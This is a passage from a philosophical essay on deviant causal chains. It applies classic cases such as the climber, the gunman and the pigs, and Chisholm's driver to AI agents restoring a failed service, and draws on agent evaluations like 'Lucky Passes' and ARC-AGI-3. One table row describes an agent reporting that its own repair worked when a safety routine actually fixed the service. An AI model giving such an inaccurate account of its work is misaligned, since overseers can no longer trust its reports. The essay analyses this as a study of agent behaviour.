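The second version meets the three conditions from the beginning of the report. If we treat the written plan as the intention, the agent intends to get the service running by restarting it, and the service ends up running. The plan is also a cause of this, provided the agent quoted the command because it was the next step. If the agent had merely copied the command from a manual it was summarising, the plan would have played no part, and the success would be a coincidence like the patient's kick. Even so, the agent didn't issue the call. An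 agent normally issues a call by emitting its text, but here the agent only mentioned a command, and the harness parsed the mention as a call.

The comparison with the climber is imperfect because a quoted command fully specifies what the agent intended, whereas nervousness carries no information about what the climber intended. If the plan had named a different service, the quotation would have named that service too, and the harness would have restarted it. The call therefore varies with the content of the plan, and it seems at first to pass the tests that Schlosser and Bishop proposed.

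The plan controlled which command ran, but the agent's decision didn't control whether it ran. The harness would have run the command even if the agent had decided to ask the operator first, or had quoted the command as something it must not do. Schlosser could say that an intention to restart has to produce the call as a restart, not as an example in an explanation. A tester therefore needs to vary an AI agent's decision as well as its plan. This is easier than with a climber, because the tester can run the agent again from the same point.

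A critic might reply that the harness isn't part of the agent. The basic action would then be emitting the text, which went as it should, and the deviance would be consequential, as in the case of the pigs, because the problem arose afterwards. The earlier choice to count the harness as part of the agent until it has read the call makes the deviance basic instead, but that choice is a convention.

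Even if the critic is right about the boundary, the case isn't much like the pigs. The gunman fired in order to kill his victim, whereas the agent didn't write the quotation in order to restart the service, so it hadn't yet tried to do what the plan said. A closer comparison is a man who plans to shoot someone the next day, but whose gun goes off while he is cleaning it and kills that person. Moving the boundary changes how we classify the deviance, but the agent didn't restart the service intentionally on either view.

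Armstrong's comparison with a computer is literally true here. Engineers can write down what should count as a tool call, whereas nobody has such a standard for a climber's nerves. Yet the harness may have followed its rules exactly, if the rules require it to run any text of a certain form. In that case the fault is in the rules, and we recognise it as a fault only because we know what the rules were for. Keil makes a similar point about the climber.

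### Faults that are only failures

A fault in tool calling produces a deviant causal chain only if the agent's plan still causes the intended result. The following faults could all occur at the restart step.

| Fault at the restart step | The service afterwards | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| The harness ignores a genuine restart call | Stays down | Failure |
| The harness runs a quoted command that the agent had rejected, and the command deletes the service's files | Stays down | Failure, with added damage |
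| The harness rejects a badly formed call, and the agent reads the error and issues a correct one | Comes back | Ordinary success after a correction |
| The harness misreads "restart this service" as "restart every service" | Comes back | Basic deviance |
| The harness runs the quoted restart command | Comes back | Basic deviance |

In the fourth row, the harness reads a different call from the one the agent intended, as if a climber had tried to open one hand and nervously opened both. The intended result still occurs, but the other services also go down briefly. The two rows with quoted commands involve the same harness fault, and whether it leads to a failure or a deviant success depends only on which command the agent quoted.

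### Evidence on what controls an agent's next action

Jia's tests concern an earlier part of the chain, between the information an agent holds and the action it selects. When the deciding piece of information came from the wrong event, one of the two models nearly always followed it, but the other did so in only 53% of cases. Models can therefore differ in how closely the recorded information controls what they do. In a separate test, Jia removed the deciding information from the prompts of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, but kept the rest of the context and the list of possible actions. The model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 3.7%.

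Jia also tried a safeguard somewhat like the shutdown Mele imagined. Before accepting an action, a small program checked whether the deciding information belonged to the current event and whether the action matched it. If the information came from another event, the program deferred the action. With this check, the share of cases in which the models followed the wrong information fell to about 3% for both.

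Some evidence suggests that this kind of control matters on more realistic tasks. Jia tried to predict when a model would find the right file to change, using 300 reported software problems. Adding a score for how closely the model's choices followed the relevant information improved the predictions from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task stopped at locating the file, so the result doesn't show whether the model would then have repaired the problem.

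None of these tests would catch the quoted command, because they measure which action a model selects, and the error occurs later, when the harness parses the output. A model could follow its plan perfectly in every test and still operate in a harness that executes commands it only meant to quote.

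## Consequential deviance between action and outcome

Even if the harness runs exactly the call an AI agent meant to issue, the call may not have the planned effect. If it brings about the goal in some other way, the deviance is consequential, as with the gunman and the pigs.

### What the gunman does intentionally

In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson has the gunman miss "by a mile" before the pigs trample the victim. Davidson concluded only that the pigs throw doubt on whether the gunman killed intentionally. Keil is firmer, saying that the gunman wanted the victim's death but not *this* death.

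On Davidson's view, the gunman did kill the victim, just as the man who turned on his light did alert the prowler. Shooting at the victim, startling the pigs and killing the victim were the same action, but the gunman did neither of the last two intentionally.

The climber performs no action when his hand opens, so for Davidson he doesn't kill his partner, even unintentionally. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, retells a case from Adam Morton that is closer to the gunman's. Leo is aiming at a man he wants revenge on, and his excitement makes him tremble so much that his finger pulls the trigger. Leo aimed intentionally but didn't fire intentionally, whereas the gunman did both intentionally and the deviance began only after his shot.

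### Requiring the right means

Jerome Shaffer proposed a solution in 1968 while discussing a case from Roderick Chisholm that resembles Louis's. In Chisholm's case, a reckless driver accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wants to kill. Shaffer argued that if an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if he also brings about the means intentionally. The driver didn't run the pedestrian over intentionally, so he didn't kill his uncle intentionally.

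Whether the gunman meets this condition depends on what counts as a means. If the means are only the steps he takes himself, he meets it, because he intentionally aimed and pulled the trigger. He fails it only if the means include what has to happen afterwards, such as the bullet reaching the victim. Keil points out that an agent who has taken all the right steps still has to rely on events going as expected.

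Shaffer's condition therefore leads to a broader proposal, that a person brings about an outcome intentionally only if it happens roughly as planned. Armstrong's version requires events to follow the pattern of the agent's practical reasoning.

John Searle required the intention to stay effective all the way to the outcome. Keil finds this absurd for a gunshot, since nothing the gunman does after firing can influence the bullet. He imagines the gunman watching the pigs and resolving to equip his next intention "with more causal power". This criticism is weaker for actions that take longer. A driver keeps steering, and an AI agent reads the result of each call before issuing the next, so their plans can keep influencing events. But Keil's objection to unexplained talk of control applies to these actions too.

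### Plans leave most details open

Keil's main objection to plan-matching is that hardly anything happens exactly as planned. Plans also leave so much out that it is often hard to say which part of the plan an unexpected event contradicts.

He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact of the matter, whereas a real shoulder either has a mole or doesn't. A plan also leaves details open, and what actually happens settles them. Some ways of settling them make the chain deviant, but even those don't have to contradict the plan. The gunman, for example, hadn't noticed the pigs, so he had no intention to avoid them.

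This seems overstated in the case of the pigs, because the gunman expected the bullet to enter his victim's body and it didn't. Keil discusses a similar objection from Andreas Kemmerling, who imagined a gunman intending to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head. This gunman has noticed the pigs and dismissed them as too unlikely to matter. Keil replies that if the pigs then kill the victim, the gunman has simply failed, because he didn't get what he intended.

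That reply treats the shot to the head as part of the goal. For most killers it would be only part of the plan, since they want the victim dead and the bullet is just how they expect to bring that about. A goal can come about even though a step in the plan never happens, and that is a natural way to describe the case with the pigs.

Keil's objection has more force against less extreme cases. He imagines a gunman who hits his victim in the head, and many years later it turns out the bullet had bounced off a rock. Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* describes a shot that misses and hits a boulder, which rolls down and kills the victim. These two cases fall between a direct hit and the stampede. Whether each matches the plan depends on how we describe the plan.

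| What happens | Plan: firing will kill him | Plan: the bullet will hit and kill him | Plan: the bullet will fly straight to his heart and kill him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit in the heart | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Direct hit in the head | Matches | Matches | Departs |
| Ricochet off a rock into the heart | Matches | Matches | Departs |
| Shot dislodges a boulder that crushes him | Matches | Departs | Departs |
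| Shot stampedes the pigs | Matches | Departs | Departs |

On the vaguest description of the plan, the stampede counts as an intentional killing, while on the most detailed one even an ordinary shot to the head does not. A description between these gives the most plausible answers, but nothing in the proposal favors it. We choose it because we already have an opinion about whether the stampede was an intentional killing. Even with that description, not everyone will agree about the ricochet, and experimenters have asked people to rate ricochets and longer chains.

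A defender can reply that "roughly as planned," like "tall," is vague but can still settle clear cases. That is reasonable, but it leaves the ricochet case undecided.

Some philosophers have tried to say how large a departure has to be. Carl Ginet described a footballer whose hard shot goes in after the goalkeeper deflects it slightly. Ginet thought the player scored intentionally, and required only that an agent "must not be too lucky". Christoph Lumer's more definite test is whether the agent would have changed his plan if he had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would presumably have taken the same shot, so he scored intentionally. Keil adopts this test.

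However, the test has trouble with the pig case. If the gunman only wanted the man dead, knowing both that his shot would miss and that the pigs would kill the victim would have given him no reason to change his plan. If he had known only that he would miss, he would have aimed differently, but a footballer who knew only that the goalkeeper would reach the ball might have aimed differently too. The test therefore gives the same answer for both, even though only the footballer succeeded intentionally. It works better for agents who care how the result comes about, such as a gunman who wants his victim to die quickly.

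### Accepting a result afterwards

Keil distinguishes deviance from failing and from adjusting the plan in time. He calls the agent in a deviant case "nature's handyman", because nature uses him to bring about a state of affairs that happens to match the agent's goal.

If the gunman notices the startled pigs in time and fires again to drive them at his victim, he kills the man intentionally. If he only watches and is pleased with the result, the chain is still deviant, because his approval contributes nothing to the death.

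Keil uses a more difficult example to discuss approval. A person who wants to die prepares four ways of dying at once. They all go wrong, someone rescues her from icy water, and three days later she dies of pneumonia. She seems to have achieved her aim if she intended to die no matter how, but she did not achieve it if she intended to die in one of the four ways she had planned. Keil suggests that we could imagine her saying "So be it" about the way things turned out.

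This suggests a class of "stoic" intentions, which accept any route to the goal, so that no causal chain could deviate from them. Keil thinks the class is probably empty. He argues that an intention can't include an event the agent didn't foresee, and that saying "so be it" afterwards only hides the fact that she didn't intend it. This later acceptance also can't matter to a causal theory, because an attitude formed after an action can't have caused it. He adds that allowing stoic intentions would make it harder to distinguish what we do from what happens to us.

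But Keil's own account of deviance also relies on hindsight. He holds that a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as the agent specifies it *afterwards*. Before firing, the gunman can only assume that nothing unusual will happen. Once he knows about the pigs, he can say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." Keil insists that this makes the original intention more specific without changing it, whereas a gunman who now denied having wanted to kill anyone would be lying.

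If hindsight can show that an event was not part of what someone meant, it should also be able to show that an event was acceptable to her. Keil says that the gunman's later statement is constrained by how he was already disposed to answer if someone with foreknowledge had asked him about the pigs. But the person in the other example might have answered in advance that any way of dying would do. Keil's constraint then supports "so be it" as much as "I didn't mean to do it like that".

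Neither statement settles the matter, because what an agent would accept can differ from what she brings about through her plan. She may be willing to accept any route to a goal without having directed events along the route that occurred. This distinction accounts for the gunman who is pleased about the pigs without implying that stoic intentions are impossible.

Keil's account also has to cover deviance that nobody discovers, as in the ricochet case. He answers that although deviance can be detected only afterwards, it isn't always detected. Someone who learns about the rock still has to ask what the gunman would have thought of the bounce, because the physical facts alone don't make the chain deviant.

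### Similar processes and similar outcomes

Bernstein distinguishes two ways events can depart from a plan. The *process* can be similar to the planned one or diverge from it, and so can the *outcome*.

- **Process-divergent:** in her version of the pigs case, a shot startles water buffalo, which trample the victim. Trampling is a very different kind of process from a direct gunshot.
- **Process-similar:** Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The noise wakes Assassin B, who works for someone else and shoots the victim dead. One gunshot has replaced another.
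- **Outcome-divergent:** Jane gradually adds a slow poison to Jacintha's toothpaste, but Jacintha chokes to death on the toothpaste. She dies, but not in the kind of way Jane planned.
- **Outcome-similar:** the victim of the two assassins dies from a gunshot, as Assassin A wanted.

The case of the two assassins shows that a causal chain can be deviant even if it resembles the agent's plan. Both the process and the outcome closely resemble Assassin A's plan, yet Bernstein thinks we should regard his shot as only an attempt. The second assassin also makes this a case of heteromesial deviance.

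Bernstein doubts that anyone could measure divergence precisely. In her example, Maya plans to poison Tegan at 10 pm as storm clouds roll in, but she is late mixing the poison, arrives at 10:45 and pushes Tegan off a balcony under a clear, starry sky. Bernstein thinks that how far the killing diverges from the plan is mostly a matter of intuition. Legal tests of remoteness would need a more definite answer.

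Maya's case also shows that events can diverge from an agent's original plan without being deviant. The process, the time and the weather all differed from what she had planned, but she changed her plan and pushed Tegan deliberately, so the killing was not deviant.

Physics doesn't provide a measure either. An unbroken transfer of energy from the action to the outcome doesn't show that a chain is normal, because it also occurs in the boulder case.

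### The crashed monitor

In the failed-service case, suppose the agent's first call is meant to restore the old configuration file but uses the wrong path, which the agent took from out-of-date documentation. The file overwrites the settings of the program that monitors the service, and the monitor crashes. A safety routine responds to the crash by restoring the last working settings for both programs and restarting them, which brings the service back.

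The agent then makes its second call as planned and restarts a service that is already running. Without the safety routine, this restart would have loaded the faulty configuration again and left the service down.

The deviance is consequential because the agent issued exactly the call it meant to issue. A sampling error in the path would have made the deviance basic. The call missed its target because the agent had a false belief about the path, much as the gunman missed because of poor aim. The crash and the safety routine correspond to the pigs.

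Yashin argues that we need to draw such boundaries whenever someone acts through a machine. He discusses brain–computer interfaces, which turn a user's brain activity into commands for a computer. If the user has to perform a mental action to issue each command, a fault in the computer's later processing produces consequential deviance. If a practised user can issue commands as directly as moving a hand, the same fault might produce basic deviance. He compares two interfaces with different sources of malfunction and finds causal deviance in only one.

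The crashed monitor is a problem for a simple version of plan-matching that only checks whether the planned steps occurred. The plan was to undo the configuration change and restart the service, and the safety routine did both in the right order, so the chain looks normal. Shaffer's condition does better because the agent didn't intentionally bring about the restored configuration. A test for deviance therefore has to check that each step happened and that the agent's calls produced it in the planned way.

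The agent's next steps determine whether the service's final state still results from a deviant chain. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's log as a sequence of tool calls, each paired with the environment's response. The crash appears in such a log only if a response includes it or the agent checks for it.

| What the agent does | What its log contains | Why the service is running at the end |
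|---|---|---|
| Reports success as planned | The wrong path, ordinary responses to every call, and a report that restoring the file fixed the service | Deviant chain |
| Discovers the crash and leaves things as they are | The same calls, then calls that read the monitor's records, and a report that the safety routine fixed the service | Deviant chain, correctly reported |
| Discovers the crash and adjusts | The same discovery, then a new plan, a call with the right path, a repair of the monitor's settings, another restart and a check | The agent's latest plan |

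The agent in the second row resembles the person who says "so be it". Its report is true, but reporting the deviance doesn't remove it. In the third row, the service still came back deviantly the first time, but the agent then incorporated the crash into its plan, and the service now runs on the configuration the agent itself restored.

The log in the first row would differ from the log of an ordinary success only in one file path. An evaluator who didn't know where the file belonged would see nothing wrong. The computer's own records would be more informative, because they would list the monitor's crash and show that the service started before the agent asked for a restart.

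### Evidence from tests of AI agents

Evaluators often check only the final state, so a deviant success and an ordinary one can receive the same score. Some recent evaluations also cover the intermediate steps, but mostly to detect poor work, which is different from deviance.

Sahoo and colleagues analysed runs of the coding agent OpenHands, using eight models, on real software problems. The agent's final fix passed the tests in 1,136 of the runs they scored. They classified 122 of these (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, went round in circles, failed to verify its work or did things in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

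These figures don't measure how often deviance occurs. An agent that tries one edit after another until something works may still fix the problem by the edit it intended. Sahoo and colleagues scored each run largely by how closely it resembled other successful runs on the same task, whereas deviance depends on the agent's own plan. An unusual run could go exactly as its agent planned, and a run with a crashed monitor might differ from a normal run in only one call.

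*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent, Fara, that had to put a phone and a set of pots in a shopping cart and then remove the phone. Fara recovered from errors inefficiently, taking 13 actions where 9 would have been enough, but the cart ended up correct. The paper calls this "success-by-persistence". If Fara was correcting its own mistakes, it was adjusting its plan, and the chain wasn't deviant.

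*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, May 2026) describes a closer case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records. It used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly assuming that clicking teleported its character. ARC Prize describes the win as "a coincidence between a misread primitive and a forgiving level". The clicks had a different effect from the one the model expected, but the level was easy enough for it to win anyway. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests any fault in how the clicks themselves were carried out.

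This resembles consequential deviance, since the basic actions succeeded and the goal came about by an unplanned route. But there was no freak event like a stampede, and the game followed its ordinary rules throughout. The main fault was the model's false belief about what a click does. The episode is also weak evidence about newer models, since Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 overall and The Decoder later reported 30.2% for Opus 5.

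The next level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept its mistaken theory, which became "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. ARC Prize concluded that models will carry such misconceptions forward unless something checks *why* they won the previous level. The agent that reports success after the monitor crashes has the same problem. Its context contains the wrong path next to a report that the repair worked, so it may well use that path again when the service next fails.

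## Success through a mistaken belief or before the planned act

The gunman fired to kill his victim, and the agent that crashed the monitor issued its call in order to repair the service. Both were already trying to reach their goals when things went wrong. Sometimes a goal comes about before anyone has tried to reach it, or because someone mistakes one thing for another. These cases are harder to place among the four stages.

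### Chisholm's driver

The best-known example is Roderick Chisholm's, published in 1966. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* retells it this way: a man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While he is driving, this desire agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a version on the blog The Grice Club (2020), the nephew expects to find his uncle at home and plans to kill him later.

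Keil imagines asking the driver, before the accident, what he intended to do. The driver would probably have said that he wanted to kill his uncle, and his uncle is now dead because of that intention.

The nephew had not yet started to kill anyone, he didn't recognise the pedestrian, and he had lost control of the car. We can find out which of these three problems matters by changing the story. In every version below, he sets out for his uncle's house intending to kill him, and his car kills his uncle on the way.

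| What happens on the way | Has he decided to run the man down? | Does he know it is his uncle? | Does he control the car? | Does he kill his uncle intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chisholm's accident | No | No | No | No |
| His uncle steps into the road, and he recognises him too late to brake | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| He runs down a man who he thinks has guessed his plan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
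| He sees his uncle and decides to run him down, but the decision unnerves him and the car swerves into his uncle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| He sees his uncle, decides to run him down and steers at him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any one of the three faults is enough to stop the killing from being intentional, and Chisholm's case has all three. This may be why people explain it differently. Ward and colleagues pointed to the driver's failure to recognize the victim, while Shaffer pointed out that the driver didn't run the pedestrian over intentionally.

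A killing can happen earlier than planned without the causal chain being deviant. In the last row, the uncle dies sooner than his nephew had planned, but the nephew has changed his plan. In the second row, the nephew is only driving to the place where he means to kill his uncle. Criminal law draws a similar line between preparing a crime and attempting it.

Dorothy Mitchell, whom Keil quotes, required an intention to last until the agent acts. The nephew in the second row meets that requirement, because he still intends to kill his uncle when the car hits him, but he isn't yet carrying out that intention.

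Keil groups Chisholm's driver, the nephew, with the gunman because both were doing something intentionally when things went wrong. The grouping fits if the nephew merely drives recklessly. If his agitation makes him lose control of the car, he is also like the climber. Either way, unlike the gunman, he is not yet trying to kill.

### Mistaken identity

In the third row, every causal link works normally. The nephew fears that the man will give him away, so he decides to run him down, steers at him and kills him. His only mistake is not realizing that the man is his uncle. Yet his intention to kill his uncle caused his uncle's death, because without it he would have had no plan to hide.

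Shaffer's condition doesn't exclude this case. Running the man down was the means by which the uncle died, and the nephew did that intentionally.

According to Keil, Christoph Lumer considers "deviant causal chain" a misnomer because it leaves out cases such as someone reaching his aim by mistaking one person for another. Here the causal chain runs normally from his mental state to his movement and from the movement to its effects, but one of his assumptions is false. Lumer therefore suggests "deviant realizations of intentions" as a collective term for these cases and the ordinary deviant chains.

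Davidson's theory handles mistaken identity better than it handles the climber's nervousness. On his account, a reason includes a belief that the particular action is of the kind the agent wants. The nephew wants to kill his uncle, but he doesn't believe that running down this man would kill his uncle. He therefore kills the man intentionally without killing his uncle intentionally, much as the officer sank the *Bismarck* by attacking a ship he took for the *Tirpitz*.

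The same requirement excludes Chisholm's driver, who doesn't believe that his driving is killing anybody. His case is a counterexample to the simple three-condition test, but not to Davidson's fuller account. The climber is a counterexample to both, because he believes that loosening his hold would rid him of the other man.

### Mele's exam

Mele described a case that a requirement about belief doesn't rule out. Fred is taking a machine-marked multiple-choice test. He first circles the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, planning to copy them onto the answer sheet later. For question 45, he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is option *a*, but his pencil slips and he circles *b*. By luck, *b* is the correct answer. Later he sees the circled *b* and fills in the space under *b* on the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer.

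Fred intends to give the right answer, and his intention causes him to give it. He also believes, correctly, that filling in this space will give the right answer. Mele still thinks it clear that Fred doesn't answer correctly on purpose, because it is "just too accidental". He compares Fred to a student who, rushing to finish, fills in a space at random. The comparison is loose, because that student succeeds by the route he planned, so his success involves luck but not a deviant causal chain.

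Mele was arguing against Myles Brand's analysis, on which an action is intentional if the agent has a plan that includes it and follows that plan. When Fred fills in the space, his plan is to give the right answer by filling in the space under *b*, and he follows it exactly. A defender of Brand could say that Fred had a more detailed plan, which was to copy the letter of his favoured answer, "bee". Mele accepts that Fred would not have followed that more detailed plan, but replies that Fred need not have had it in mind by the time he filled in the answer sheet. Adams suggests that Mele could strengthen the reply by having Fred temporarily forget his earlier plan.

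Mele called the problem "tertiary waywardness". Fred fills in the space he means to fill in, so the link between his intention and his movement is sound. Filling in that space on this test *is* giving the correct answer, so nothing can go wrong between the two. His reasoning from the circled letter to the intention to fill in the space is also sound. The error came before he formed that intention, when he circled the letter by mistake.

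Keil applies Mele's term to Lumer's cases of mistaken identity, but these differ from Fred's case. Mele says that Fred's case involves a wayward causal chain, which begins with the slip of the pencil, whereas Lumer's point is that a success can be deviant without one. The nephew who runs down the supposed informer might fail to recognise his uncle just because it is dark. He also has a false belief about the man he is steering at. Fred is right that *b* is the correct answer but, as Adams points out, wrongly thinks that the letter he circled earlier stands next to "bee". Lumer's collective term is broad enough to include Fred, but Mele's term doesn't fit the nephew.

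### Adams's feedback loop

Adams thinks that the false belief is incidental and that Fred's real problem is a loss of control. He proposes that a person does something intentionally just in case three conditions hold:

1. The person has an intention to do it.
2. A feedback loop controls the person's movements. The results of the movements come back as new information, which the person compares with the intention and uses to correct errors.
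3. The movements that produce the result depend on this process.

Someone could break the loop by holding a person's arm still, blindfolding them, or misinforming them that they have done one thing when they have done another. Fred misinforms himself by taking the circled *b* as a sign that he has circled the letter next to "bee", when he hasn't. The climber fails the third condition, because nervousness alone is enough to open his hand.

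Adams didn't apply his conditions to Chisholm's driver, but they correctly imply that the nephew didn't kill his uncle intentionally. When he hits his uncle, he isn't yet making any movements directed at killing him, so there is nothing for the loop to control.

Keil's complaint that causal theorists leave control unexplained seems a little unfair to Adams, who explains it in terms of output, feedback and correction. A bigger problem for Adams is that people often have false beliefs about the steps they have completed, and most of these beliefs don't stop them from acting intentionally. Fred could still have answered intentionally if he had wrongly believed that he circled the letter in pencil rather than pen. Adams says that circling the letter next to "bee" was an *essential* sub-goal from Fred's point of view. But deciding which sub-goals are essential is much like deciding how detailed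 a plan is, which was already the difficulty with plan-matching.

### Whether these are deviant chains at all

Lumer's observation is a good reason not to count cases of mistaken identity as deviant. The nephew's deliberation, his steering and the collision all went normally. Davidson's point about descriptions explains why he didn't kill his uncle intentionally, without appeal to the causal route. Calling the case deviant would group a mistake about who someone is with cases like the stampede, where the causal route itself is abnormal.

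On the other hand, the nephew's false belief helps cause what he does, so it belongs to the chain as much as the climber's nerves do. The contrast between a chain that goes astray and a false belief is also weaker than it looks. Keil argues that nature has no right or wrong ways of bringing things about. The chain through the pigs went astray only relative to what the gunman expected, and the nephew's expectations were wrong too.

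Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, argues that supporters of the causal theory have no causal notion of deviance. If he is right, they can't exclude mistaken identity from the deviant cases on the grounds that it involves no causal fault. He also finds that their opponents, who explain actions by goals, have trouble with counterfactual situations, and he calls the dispute a stalemate.

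It seems best to count the nephew's and Fred's cases as deviant causal chains, since both fit the definition. Lumer's warning still matters in practice, because someone who looks only for a disturbed link will miss such cases.

### A rehearsal that changes things

An AI agent can also reach its goal before it tries to. In the failed-service case, suppose that a single rollback tool restores the previous configuration file and restarts the service. The tool has a dry-run option that makes it list the changes it would make without making them. The agent plans to do a dry run, read the list and then run the rollback for real. But a bug makes the tool ignore the option, so the agent's dry-run call restores the file and restarts the service, and the service works again.

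Everything the agent planned for the real rollback has happened, in the planned order and through the planned tool. The agent knew which service it was dealing with and issued the call it meant to issue. But like the nephew who recognises his uncle too late to brake, it was only preparing for the act that was supposed to bring about the result.

The deviance is consequential because the fault lies between action and outcome: after the agent issued the call, the tool did something other than what the call specified. The case still differs from the pigs case, because the gunman's shot would have killed his victim if it had gone as planned, whereas the rehearsal would have left the service down.

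The success would have been intentional if the agent had issued the call without the rehearsal option, or if it had known about the bug and made the same call to get the service running. If a tester made the agent conclude after the rehearsal that a rollback would be a bad idea, the service would still be running, which would show that the repair did not depend on the agent's decision.

The agent might not notice what has happened. If the tool's output looks like an ordinary rehearsal list, the agent will go on to run the rollback for real. If the tool undoes whichever change came last, this second run will undo the restoration of the old file, which brings back the faulty configuration and takes the service down again.

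### The right correction in the wrong file

In a case of mistaken identity, suppose the agent decides that the service failed because someone put a wrong database address in its main settings file. It plans to restore the old address and restart the service. Two folders contain a file with the same name, and the agent writes to the one it takes for the main file without opening it first. It has actually written to the other file, which overrides the main settings and contained the wrong address. The main file was fine. After the restart, the service works.

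Before it acted, the agent was wrong about which file contained the bad address and about which file it was changing. The two mistakes cancelled out, so its edit corrected the file that contained the bad address. The rest of the chain works correctly. The harness reads the call correctly, the computer changes the file named in the call, and the service loads the corrected address. In the case of the crashed monitor, a false belief about a path also sent the call to the wrong place, but a safety routine repaired the service there, whereas here the agent's own edit repairs it.

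The agent meant to restore the service by correcting the address, and it did, so someone might say that it succeeded intentionally. But it had no reason to think that changing *this* file would help, because it took all its evidence to be about the other file.

The success would have been intentional if the agent had seen the wrong address in the file before correcting it. It would then have known that it was changing the faulty setting, and it would hardly have mattered whether this was the main file. Learning only that it had the wrong file would not have been enough, because the agent would then have edited the main file and the service would have stayed down.

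A small change to the story makes the agent's case like Fred's. Suppose the agent correctly works out the path of the main file, but a sampling error puts the other folder into the path when it writes its plan. Several steps later, it copies the path from the plan into its call, just as Fred copied the circled letter. The call matches the plan, so a tester would have to compare the plan with the reasoning before it to find the error.

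Checking that the service responds doesn't close Adams's feedback loop in this case either. The check shows that the service is running, but not which file the agent changed. To find out, the agent would have to compare the path it wrote to with the one it had originally worked out.

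## Deviance through another agent

In most of the cases so far, an accident or a mistake diverted the causal chain from its planned route. Another agent can also divert it on purpose. John Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" in *Natural Agency* (1989) for chains that run "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second agent" (quoted in Buckareff 2025, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*). Bishop had in mind a second agent who acts before the first agent's body moves, but the word is also useful when the second agent acts between the movement and its outcome.

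### Peacocke's neurophysiologist

Christopher Peacocke described the best-known case in 1979. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention directly from her brain and decides to carry it out. He stimulates the nerves to her muscles, and her body moves exactly as she intended, down to which arm rises and how fast.

If the patient had intended to raise her right arm, or to raise it faster, the neurophysiologist would have stimulated different nerves. Her movement therefore varies with her intention in as much detail as an ordinary movement does, unlike that of Davidson's climber. Peacocke still denied that the movement was her action. This was awkward for him because he had proposed that intentional behaviour is sensitive in this way, as Stout (2007) recounts in *Two ways to understand causality in agency*.

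Peacocke's reason was that agents must originate their own actions. Myles Brand similarly held that other people can guide, order or even hypnotise someone into acting, but "no one can perform someone else's action". Bishop gives a more informative explanation, which is that once the patient has formed her intention, it is up to the neurophysiologist whether and how her body moves. This is true even if he adopts a policy of always matching her intentions, since he could abandon the policy at any time.

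A person whose movements are controlled by someone else might not notice anything unusual. Stout retells Robert Audi's story about Tom, who intends to look at his watch to cut a conversation short. Ann likes to think she is making people do things they would have done anyway. She presses some buttons, and Tom looks at his watch exactly when and how he meant to, without noticing her influence. Stout thinks a goal-directed mechanism produced the movement, but the mechanism was Ann's, not Tom's. He compares this to a gust of wind blowing open a window, which hits the button of a tumble dryer. The wind caused the washing to dry, but the dryer dried it. Stout admits he hasn't explained what makes a mechanism belong to someone.

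### Helpers who only hold a wire

Peacocke's verdict becomes harder to defend when the second agent does less. In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar uses the term "prosthetic agents" for people who take over part of the causal chain from someone else's intention to her movement. He borrows an example from Bishop, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves, the patient's signals pass through the wires, and her arm goes up. She surely raised her arm, although the causal chain included the assistant's intentional act of holding the wires.

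Peacocke excluded the neurophysiologist's case by stipulating that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. Aguilar objects that this is arbitrary. Causal theorists usually allow a chain to pass through actions as freely as through nerves or wires, so they need to explain what goes wrong in the neurophysiologist's case.

Like Adams, Bishop looked for the explanation in feedback, here meaning the information about limbs and muscles that returns to the brain. He required that the movement vary with the intention, and added that any feedback must return to the agent's own mental processes "if to anyone's". In Peacocke's case the neurophysiologist receives the feedback, but when the assistant holds the wires, the patient does.

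This condition faces objections from both sides. Ruben, in his review *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, argues that it excludes too much. He imagines a helper who holds together the two ends of a patient's snapped artificial nerve, watching how she moves and adjusting his hold as needed. Even if the feedback goes to the helper and not to the patient, she still acts. If surgeons had installed a device that made the same adjustments, nobody would say that it had stopped her from acting.

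Aguilar argues that the condition also lets in too much. If the neurophysiologist passed the feedback on to the patient's brain, Bishop's condition would be satisfied, but he would still be moving her arm for her. Aguilar also imagines a patient who relies on mirrors and fake images to steer her body. If she happened to move as she intended, the match would be accidental, even though feedback had reached her. False visual feedback can fool real people. In an experiment published in 1963, T. I. Nielsen showed people someone else's hand moving in step with their own, and they strongly believed it was theirs.

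Bishop called his proposal the "Final Breakthrough". Aguilar thinks nobody has made that breakthrough yet, and these objections support him. But the two helpers differ in a simpler way. The neurophysiologist chooses which movement occurs and when, while the assistant can only prevent the movement by letting go. Ruben's helper is more like the assistant, because his adjustments follow signals that the patient has already sent. This difference is enough to classify most cases with two agents, though it doesn't provide the definition of control that the causal theory needs.

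### Manipulation and ordinary causes

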